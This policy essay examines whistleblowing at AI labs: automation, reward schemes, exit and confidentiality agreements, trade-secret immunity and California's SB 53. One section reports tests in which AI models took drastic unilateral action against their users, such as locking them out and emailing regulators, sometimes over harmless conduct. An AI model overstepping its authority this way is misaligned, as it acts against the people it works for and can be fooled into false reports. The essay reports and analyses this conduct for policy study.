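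The number of witnesses could fall sharply if automation continues. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes one possible future in which humans still set the direction but a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder. If 5% of staff would witness a given breach, a company of 4,000 would have 200 witnesses and a company of 100 would have five. At p = 1%, five witnesses give a 5% chance of a report. The 5% share may be too low for a small company, where people tend to know more about each other's work, but even if 30 of the 100 knew, the chance would be only 26%.

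Outsiders might not notice the change. Toner and colleagues warn that AI could sideline employees before a company's hiring and firing patterns change. A lab could keep thousands of researchers on its payroll while few of them still saw how it trained its models. Participants in Toner's workshop also expected automated research to produce fewer outputs that humans can read and leave less time to read them. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Any lab in that position will want to speed up review, and the simplest way is to have humans read less of the code.

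Automation also weakens the case for using whistleblowers to find secret projects, though Scher ranks them first among the ways to do so. He observes that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power, but once AI systems can do the research, "only compute is needed". A covert project might then need people to run a data center but hardly any researchers who could report it.

Labs can bring in witnesses from outside. Anthropic has promised employee-like access to evaluators, who will come from several organizations, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. An evaluator who has a different employer and no equity in the company is less likely to share the staff's reasons for silence. But a handful of evaluators cannot watch 30,000 agents, so their usefulness will depend on which records they choose to examine.

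### AI systems as witnesses

If AI agents take over the work, they might also take over some of the reporting. An agent that modifies the approval script can read the code and may have been trained on the lab's published framework. It also has no salary or equity to lose by reporting a breach.

The best-known evidence that a model might act on such information comes from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), the safety report for the two models. In some tests, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a command line, told it to take initiative, and put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found signs of fraud in a fictional drug company's clinical trial and tried to alert federal regulators. Anthropic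 warned that the model could make mistakes if its information was incomplete or misleading, and advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage such bold action.

Later tests by Anthropic showed how such mistakes might happen. *Petri* (October 2025) introduced an automated tool for probing models in simulated situations, some set in fictional organizations that appeared to be doing wrong. Whether the models decided to report depended partly on how much freedom they had and whether the organization's leaders were complicit. But some models tried to report explicitly harmless conduct, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

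Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Prompting the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complex task or a more detailed workflow lowered it. Research agents inside labs usually have complex tasks and detailed workflows, so results from tests that encourage boldness probably overstate how often these agents would report a breach.

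Developers have since told their models not to contact outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle, but tells Claude to basically rule it out for now. Anthropic reasons that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not set up ways to handle such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, similarly tells them not to act as enforcers of law or morality and gives whistleblowing as an example.

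These policies protect labs from embarrassment, but there are also good safety reasons for them. A model that overrides its users whenever it suspects wrongdoing is hard to control, and anybody who can feed it false documents can get it to report an innocent company. Even if agents wrongly contacted the authorities only once in every million decisions, a lab whose agents made a billion decisions a month would generate 1,000 mistaken reports in that time.

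The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of independent witnesses. Copies of one model share the same training, so a company that trains the model not to report changes the behavior of every copy. It can also give the work to a "helpful-only" version, which would not refuse the work, let alone report it. SB 53 forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting, but it does not stop them from retraining a model that reports more than they want.

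A safer arrangement would give an AI system the specific job of looking for breaches and let someone outside the lab choose the system and receive its findings. Scher's version would screen a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and could pass on only the findings that bear on compliance, so inspectors would not learn trade secrets. He adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the screening took place every time, and they would need a reviewing model that nobody could trick and that would not sabotage the check.

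This kind of screening works best with a clear rule. A model could search a year of approval logs for responses that came too quickly for a human to have made them, and an inspector could verify the result in minutes. A model asked to find research that "materially advances capabilities" would face the same problem as a human employee. For now, automated warnings inside labs go to the company's own staff, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

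## Whether insiders report, and what rewards change: evidence from other industries

The chance that any one witness reports a breach, p, is hard to measure in any industry, because people who see wrongdoing and tell nobody rarely appear in any record. Studies of other industries have mostly covered people who did report, or frauds that came to light, so they give only a rough idea of p. They do show what people suffer for reporting and how often employees expose a fraud, and they offer some evidence that money changes behavior.

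### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowing cases to advise governments on setting up an office to receive and investigate tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri built the dataset, typically spending 90 to 180 minutes on a case and using interviews and press reports to record what the person did, why, and what happened next. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives a range or a minimum.

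| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

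The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated, middle-aged man with a good position in a large organization. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside their organization, but almost all eventually reported outside it. This suggests that many people go to an authority or a journalist only after their own organization has disappointed them.

Money was part of the motive in eight cases. That count is weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted purely for money.

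Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged people from reporting. They found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anybody would act on the report in at least 40%. The sample includes only people who reported anyway, and employees who stayed silent may well have felt the same pressures more strongly.

That omission limits what the other figures can show. Suppose 100 employees see the same fraud and one reports it out of conscience. A study of that one person would find a moral motive in 100% of cases, although p was only 1%. Many of the other 99 may also have thought the fraud was wrong. The 87% figure therefore describes people who reported and had some success, and doesn't measure how often conscience is enough to make someone report.

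The sample also favors famous cases, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Few anonymous whistleblowers become famous, which probably explains much of the 13% figure. A dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story, so the sample may overstate retaliation. But it also leaves out people whose employers silenced them before their reports had any effect, so it may instead understate retaliation. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but found too little to publish separately.

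### How often employees expose a fraud

A list of frauds is better than a list of whistleblowers for measuring how often employees report, because it includes cases in which employees said nothing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) built such a list from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. It kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as suits that a judge dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom.

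Dyck and colleagues found about 800 news articles per case and used them to work out who first brought each fraud to light. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal because its reporting started the scandal.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, 7%. The employees' share may be too low, since insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers.

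The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 24% of the frauds (calculated from ACFE's figures).

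The two studies define fraud differently, but both suggest that employees expose a substantial minority of the frauds that come to light. Neither includes frauds that nobody discovered, and neither measures p, because a fraud may have had many witnesses. If each fraud in Dyck's sample had 20 witnesses (an invented number) who decided independently whether to report, a p of about 0.9% would be enough for employees to expose 17% of the frauds. Accounting for undiscovered frauds would lower that estimate of p, while accounting for frauds that a journalist or regulator exposed before any employee had decided what to do would raise it.

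ACFE's cases are also a poor match for a lab that breaks its own rules, because its definition of occupational fraud covers people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources, which makes the employer the victim. A manager who hears about theft from the company usually wants to stop it. Among whistleblowers in ACFE's cases who went to an individual instead of a hotline, 32% first told their direct supervisor. At a lab, an engineer who reports a script that approves every training run may be reporting it to the person who asked for the script.

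The frauds in Dyck's study are closer to this situation, since a company's own management had allegedly misled outsiders. Exposing them was correspondingly risky for employees. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with named employees, the company allegedly fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

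### Whether money makes a difference

Some employees in Dyck's sample could expect a large payment. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees are more likely to have this option. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in all other industries. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level and remained after controlling for other differences between industries. Employees who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average.

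This is good evidence that rewards matter, but it doesn't show how much, because the figures compare shares of exposed frauds. If journalists, auditors and everyone else exposed as many frauds per company in health care as elsewhere, health care employees must have exposed about four times as many per company as employees elsewhere. But employees' share would also be higher if the others were worse at finding health care fraud, even if employees reported no more often. The percentages also imply that only about one case in nine came from health care, so the 41% is probably based on fewer than 30 frauds.

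By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased employees' role in exposing fraud. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the result is a reason to doubt that forbidding retaliation will be enough by itself. In a 2010 summary of their findings, they recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and said experience in health care suggested that this need not lead to too many frivolous suits.

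Experiments also find that people offered a reward are more likely to report, according to a literature review by Niklas Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. The experiments conflict on whether money crowds out moral motives, making people who would have reported out of duty less willing once it looks like a transaction. In interviews that Beri and Baker also cite, 26 people who had brought False Claims Act cases against drug companies named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to collect a share of any recovery. Rewards evidently don't drive away all such people, but the interviews didn't include employees whom the prospect of payment may have put off.

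Even a modest increase in p, the chance that any one witness reports, would matter in a small team. Suppose a reward raised p from 1% to 4%, roughly the largest effect the health care comparison could support. With ten independent witnesses, the chance of at least one report would rise from about 10% to 34%. With five, it would rise from 5% to 18%. A reward might also help when the whole staff trusts its leaders, because an employee who still trusts them may want the money. But it would not help if the staff believed that nothing was wrong, because they would have nothing to report.

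### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's reward program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by voluntarily giving the agency original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The SEC then pays out 10–30% of the money it collects, split among everyone who qualifies. Awards come from a fund that the agency fills with money from lawbreakers, so Congress doesn't have to appropriate money for them each year.

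Someone who waits until the SEC asks for the information doesn't count as a volunteer. If the maximum award would probably be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower with nothing counting against them should get the full 30%. Otherwise it considers how important the information was and how much the person helped. It can pay more to someone who reported internally first, and less to someone who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In the 2025 fiscal year it reduced eight awards because of delay.

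When several people share an award, the agency often considers who reported each piece of information first. That gives a junior engineer a reason to report without waiting for the safety team to do so.

The table combines the 2025 figures with those in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

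| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | People paid | Average per person | Monetary relief in SEC cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | $1.1 billion |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that two people split about $98 million in 2024. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) describes an award of more than $50 million in April 2026 that made up nearly a third of that year's total. Most people who send a tip get nothing. In one year, 65 people received awards and 26,000 tips came in, or about one person for every 400 tips. That ratio is only a rough guide,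 because awards come some time after the tips that earned them.

Even a useful tip can go unpaid. One whistleblower in 2025 helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and saved them significant time, but the SEC paid nothing because it had collected nothing by the time of its final order. The drop in monetary relief in 2026 could reduce later awards for many more whistleblowers, since awards are a percentage of the money collected. Any reward tied to fines depends on how willing and able the enforcer is to win them.

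Critics worry that rewards attract false tips. The SEC does receive many useless ones, and two people sent about 12,000 of the tips it received in 2025. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. A company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the rules has little reason to obey them. A false tip that investigators throw away doesn't weaken that incentive, but it does take up their time. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower office, which has 30 to 50 staff, is severely understaffed. An AI office with a smaller budget would have the same problem, and would also struggle to find people who can read a training log.

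### A percentage of a small fine

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If California added an SEC-style reward of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 for a single violation with the maximum penalty. If it also adopted the SEC's threshold, she would receive nothing, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million.

Whether $300,000 is enough depends on what she stands to lose. Let F be the fine, s her share of it and q the chance that her report leads to a fine the state collects. Let r be the chance that she loses her job over the report and L the value of the equity she would lose with it. Looking only at the money, reporting pays if

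q × s × F > r × L

If q is 50%, an optimistic guess, and s is 30%, the expected reward from a $1 million fine is $150,000. I assume r is 20%, the lower end of Beri and Baker's range for unjust dismissal.

| Equity at risk | Expected loss from reporting | Fine needed for the reward to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $0.7 million |
| $2 million | $400,000 | $2.7 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $13.3 million |

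These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out lost salary and the difficulty of finding another job in a small industry. It also assumes that nobody else shares the award. At SB 53's cap, the award might cover the expected loss for an employee with $500,000 in equity, but not for one with $2 million.

If a court instead counted each training run that the script approved as a separate violation, 400 such runs would bring the maximum penalty to $400 million, and 10–30% of that would be $40 million to $120 million. A whistleblower could hardly count on that when deciding whether to report, because it would depend on how the Attorney General framed the case and what a judge accepted.

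Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. They rely partly on theoretical work by Yehonatan Givati, who found that the best reward increases with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Both are likely to be high in AI. Beri and Baker illustrate what a career at a top lab can be worth with Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses.

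Raising the whistleblower's percentage of a $1 million fine can increase the reward only so much. Beri and Baker argue that the reward also has to stay below the fine, or the whistleblower and the company could profit by staging a violation. With a $5 million reward and a $1 million fine, they would have $4 million to split. A leading lab would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that sum, but a program has to cover smaller companies too.

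Larger fines would therefore do more than a larger reward percentage, and Beri and Baker recommend fines high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. They also advise governments to introduce such a program gradually, since companies might cite very generous rewards as a reason to resist audits. The state could then lose inspectors who might have checked the additional tips.

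A legislature could also compensate whistleblowers for the salary and equity they lose, regardless of the size of the fine. Someone would then have to value shares in a private company and decide whether the employee lost them because of the report. The money would also have to come from a source other than a $1 million penalty.

### Reports that no fine can pay for

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty pays nothing if the company hasn't broken a rule. Suppose a lab's framework doesn't mention human approval of training runs, and an engineer reports that agents start every run without it. Her report might be more important than one about a late safety document, but only the late document could lead to a penalty, and so to a reward. Rewards might therefore encourage staff to look for technical violations, while leaving the most serious lawful risks to be reported only by people who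 act from conscience.

The SEC's program might fill a small part of this gap. If a lab falsely told investors that humans approved every run, the statement might violate securities law even if SB 53 didn't apply, and an employee who reported it could qualify for an award. Such cases may become more common as labs sell shares to the public. But the SEC would be enforcing honesty toward investors, so it would have little reason to act against a lab that told them openly what it was doing.

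The fraud studies also come from a setting where other people have reasons to investigate. Every case in Dyck's sample involved shareholders who sued over their losses, and the median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000. Missing money can lead an auditor to a fraud without a tip, and investigators can usually compare the accounts with bank records. A breach like the approval script leaves no missing money, so employees might be the ones who reveal nearly all such breaches that are discovered, but most might never be discovered.

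The evidence still favors offering rewards for reports of clear violations. The health care comparison and the experiments both suggest that more people would report, while the evidence for crowding out is mixed. But rewards at the level of SB 53's fines would mostly appeal to people with little equity to lose, such as contractors, recent hires and former staff who have already sold their shares. Some of these people can read an approval log as well as anyone, but they are less likely to know what senior researchers and executives have decided to do with it.

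## Confidentiality agreements, equity and company reporting policies

An employee deciding whether to report a breach has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and she may own shares she can sell only when the company lets her. Both make reporting riskier for her, even before any manager threatens her. A reward has to outweigh that risk, and a whistleblower law can remove only part of it.

### What the contracts do

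A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from disclosing what they learn at work, typically even after they leave. Labs define confidential information broadly. The general release that OpenAI (2024) asked departing staff to sign counted "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices" as proprietary information. An engineer who told an outsider about the script that approves every training run would be disclosing an operational procedure.

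A court might well enforce such an agreement if she gave the approval log to a reporter, but probably not if she gave it to the Attorney General. California's Labor Code already forbids employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and SB 53 also bans terms that silence covered employees.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including criticism that is true and reveals no secret. A former employee might breach it by saying in an interview that a lab's leaders are careless. Any report to a regulator criticizes the company, so a cautious employee may assume that the clause covers reports too, even where the law exempts them.

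Equity gives the company a different kind of influence. Private labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest over several years. Once vested, they belong to the employee, but she can't sell them on a stock exchange and usually has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his locked-up OpenAI equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if no contract mentions criticism.

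Current staff also risk dismissal for mishandling information. Whistleblower laws forbid an employer to punish a protected disclosure but still let it enforce ordinary security rules, so a dispute can depend on whether the employer was punishing a disclosure or enforcing a rule. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company attributed the decision to their handling of sensitive information and denied that it concerned their safety warnings. The three dispute this, and according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. Colleagues who can't tell which account is right may share less with outsiders, including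 evaluators they are allowed to talk to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticize the company. Vox published the documents the following week. In a letter, OpenAI told departing employees with vested units that they would lose those units unless they signed a release within 60 days.

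| Subject | What the departing employee accepted |
|---|---|
| Legal claims | She gave up past claims against OpenAI, including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed |
| Government agencies | She could give them information, but waived any money an agency recovered on her behalf |
| Proprietary information | She needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose it |
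| Criticism | She would make no disparaging statement "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" |
| The release itself | She could discuss its terms only with immediate family and her lawyer, tax adviser or accountant |
| Breach | OpenAI could take back her equity and recover its legal fees |
| Disputes | Both sides would use private arbitration, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees |

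The release therefore did not forbid an engineer from telling the state about the approval script, and one paragraph expressly allowed her to inform any state or federal agency. But the paragraph that required the chief operating officer's consent made no exception for this. A lawyer reading both would probably conclude that she could make the report, but an employee without a lawyer might see only that she needed permission and could lose her equity.

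OpenAI gave former employees little time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and company representatives pressed the employees to sign when they asked for more time. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity let OpenAI decide who could sell. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

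A court might not have upheld all of these terms. A commenter in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* thought the agreement was unenforceable because contract law generally doesn't let a company impose new terms without giving something in return, and OpenAI was offering only units that the employee had already earned. But the commenter had neither seen the contracts nor researched California law, and OpenAI could have replied that its original unit grants already required a release. Even so, agreeing to release legal claims doesn't obviously mean agreeing to lifelong silence. To settle the question, an employee would have had to pay half the cost of an arbitration and risk paying OpenAI's legal fees as well. Vox reports that most former employees gave in.

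Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In an online discussion that simeon_c started about compensating him, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Together, these figures imply that the family would have had about $350,000 left. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He avoided the new obligations, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

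The reward calculation for a hypothetical whistleblower assumed a 20% chance that she would lose her equity. An employee who believed, after reading OpenAI's letter, that any report would cost her the equity would put it near 100%. With $2 million at stake and the other assumptions unchanged, the fine needed for a reward to match her expected loss would rise from $2.7 million to $13.3 million. Her decision would be the same even if a court would not have let OpenAI take the units, because it depends on what she believes would happen.

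Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on 18 May. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox found his signature on the incorporation documents, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

OpenAI then removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In a memo to former staff described by NBC Los Angeles, the company promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed, which covered people like Kokotajlo. OpenAI also released former employees from existing non-disparagement clauses unless the obligation was mutual. Vox criticized the company for not committing to let critics and people who refused to sign take part in tender offers. A spokesperson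 said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

Some former employees may have stayed silent even after OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement clauses. In *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, one describes realizing, after being released, that another obligation still forbade mentioning that the clause had existed. The former employee asked for and got permission from human resources to discuss the clause, but wondered whether others were staying silent for the same reason.

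In July 2024 the dispute reached the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a complaint by anonymous whistleblowers and a letter of 1 July to the agency's chair. The letter asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, calls OpenAI's contracts illegal.

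The exit release allowed employees to inform agencies, which weakens the charge that OpenAI barred such reports. It also had them waive recoveries, which is harder to defend because an employee could easily read the waiver as giving up the award that the SEC pays for a successful tip. OpenAI could answer that an award is payment for information, and that the waiver covered only money an agency recovered for the employee.

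Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. Requiring employees to ask first would defeat much of the purpose of confidential reporting, since they would have to identify themselves to the company they wanted to report.

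### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind faced a similar dispute in Britain two years later. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's increasing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life.

On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the same issue, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He complained that it made no exception for protected disclosures, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed.

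Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found they had agreed to the same clause. The clause is unlikely to have deterred people who didn't know about it, but it could deter them now that they did. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from its terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and the new terms still restrict people while they work at Google. Employees want Google to amend the existing contracts as well, because for now they have only an executive's word.

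UK law already voids such a clause to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* concluded that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was to "basically intimidate people". That conclusion is too broad, because the law might not void the clause for some kinds of criticism. A researcher who objects to a lawful military contract, for example, may not be making a protected disclosure, and Google's promise not to enforce the clause would then matter a good deal.

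### Trade secrets and the right to report

Labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Once a rival learns how a lab trains its models, no court order can make the rival forget it. A public description of how a lab protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Spying on labs is a real threat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

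These reasons justify confidentiality agreements better than they justify non-disparagement clauses. A confidentiality agreement already covers secrets, and defamation law gives a company a remedy for damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement clause mostly adds control over opinions and over true facts that aren't secret.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. American law has had a partial answer to that worry since 2016, when Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The immunity it created, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, prevents courts from holding a person liable under federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

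- She makes it in confidence.
- She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
- Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The engineer who found the approval script could therefore give the Attorney General's office the log and the code, even if both contained trade secrets. She could show them to her own lawyer first. The statute covers suspected violations, so she wouldn't have to be right. A separate provision covers trade secrets in documents filed in court under seal.

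She would have no immunity under this section if she sent the same files to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. She might also have none if her lab had never promised human approval, because she would then be reporting a danger rather than a suspected violation of law.

The section's wording covers only liability under trade-secret law. Even if a whistleblower's report meets the conditions, she needs a different law to protect her job, and the company might still try to sue her for breach of contract. The section also does not excuse unlawful access to files. If the company sued her over trade secrets anyway, she might have to show in court that she had acted in confidence and only to report suspected wrongdoing.

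The act requires employers' confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors to mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that omits the notice can still sue under the act, but it can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from a person it failed to inform. The penalty is mild, and a notice in a long contract may do little to help someone who signed it years ago.

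### The labs' own reporting policies

A company's reporting policy could tell employees much of this in plain language, along with who investigates a complaint and what happens if it concerns the chief executive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, asks labs to publish these policies, which it says contain no trade secrets. Its *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* cites SEC figures according to which three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards in one year had first tried to raise the problem inside their organization.

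AIWI rates companies on how much they disclose about their reporting systems, not on how well those systems work. It distinguishes companies that disclose only that a policy exists from those that publish the policy, and reserves its top level for companies that also publish results. AIWI credited only OpenAI, of the six companies, with publishing its policy, and none published results. The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, so the rating may be out of date for Anthropic.

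The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, adds two Chinese developers.

| Company | What outsiders could find |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, published after the dispute over its exit agreements |
| Anthropic | Only that a policy existed, when AIWI rated it |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI | Only that a policy existed |
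| Alibaba | No separate policy, but a code of ethics that sends reports to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation |
| Z.ai | No policy, and the company skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing |

The topics a policy covers matter as much as whether it is published. Alibaba's code covers violations of the law, the code itself and related company policies. A survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked whether companies also covered breaches of their public safety frameworks and credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy. Covering such concerns would let an engineer report that agents start training runs unsupervised, even if her lab had never promised to supervise them.

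On a question about independence in the same survey, at least two companies chose the answer that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. If accurate, that would remove one obvious obstacle to a complaint about an executive, but these are the companies' own descriptions.

The institute's latest grades, from July 2026, have the same weakness. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. Only five companies completed the survey. A lab could therefore score well even if its staff distrusted the reporting channel.

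AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. AIWI gives no figures, though, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually dissatisfied. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation would be hard to apply to a slower promotion or a withheld invitation.

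According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company over its campaign. The company seems to have been wary of outside interest in the subject.

AIWI wants labs to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and what share of whistleblowers later leave the company. SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but employees also need to learn about it without drawing attention to themselves. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically received a notice when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing.

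## What California's SB 53 protects, requires and leaves out

An employee who distrusts her company's reporting channel can go to the state instead. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects some lab employees who do so. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the chapter's effective date as 1 January 2026. The chapter supplements section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older whistleblower law for employees in every industry. How much protection an employee gets depends on her job and on whether her lab has broken a law or only done something dangerous.

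### Who can report what

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, the protection applies even if disclosing such information is part of her job, so it includes safety staff whose work is to find problems. Because SB 53 is a state statute, the section also protects any lab employee who reports a breach of it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) expressly preserves that right for employees outside the covered group.

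SB 53 extended whistleblower protection to covered employees' reports that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the developer has broken no law. Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protected only reports of unlawful conduct, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.

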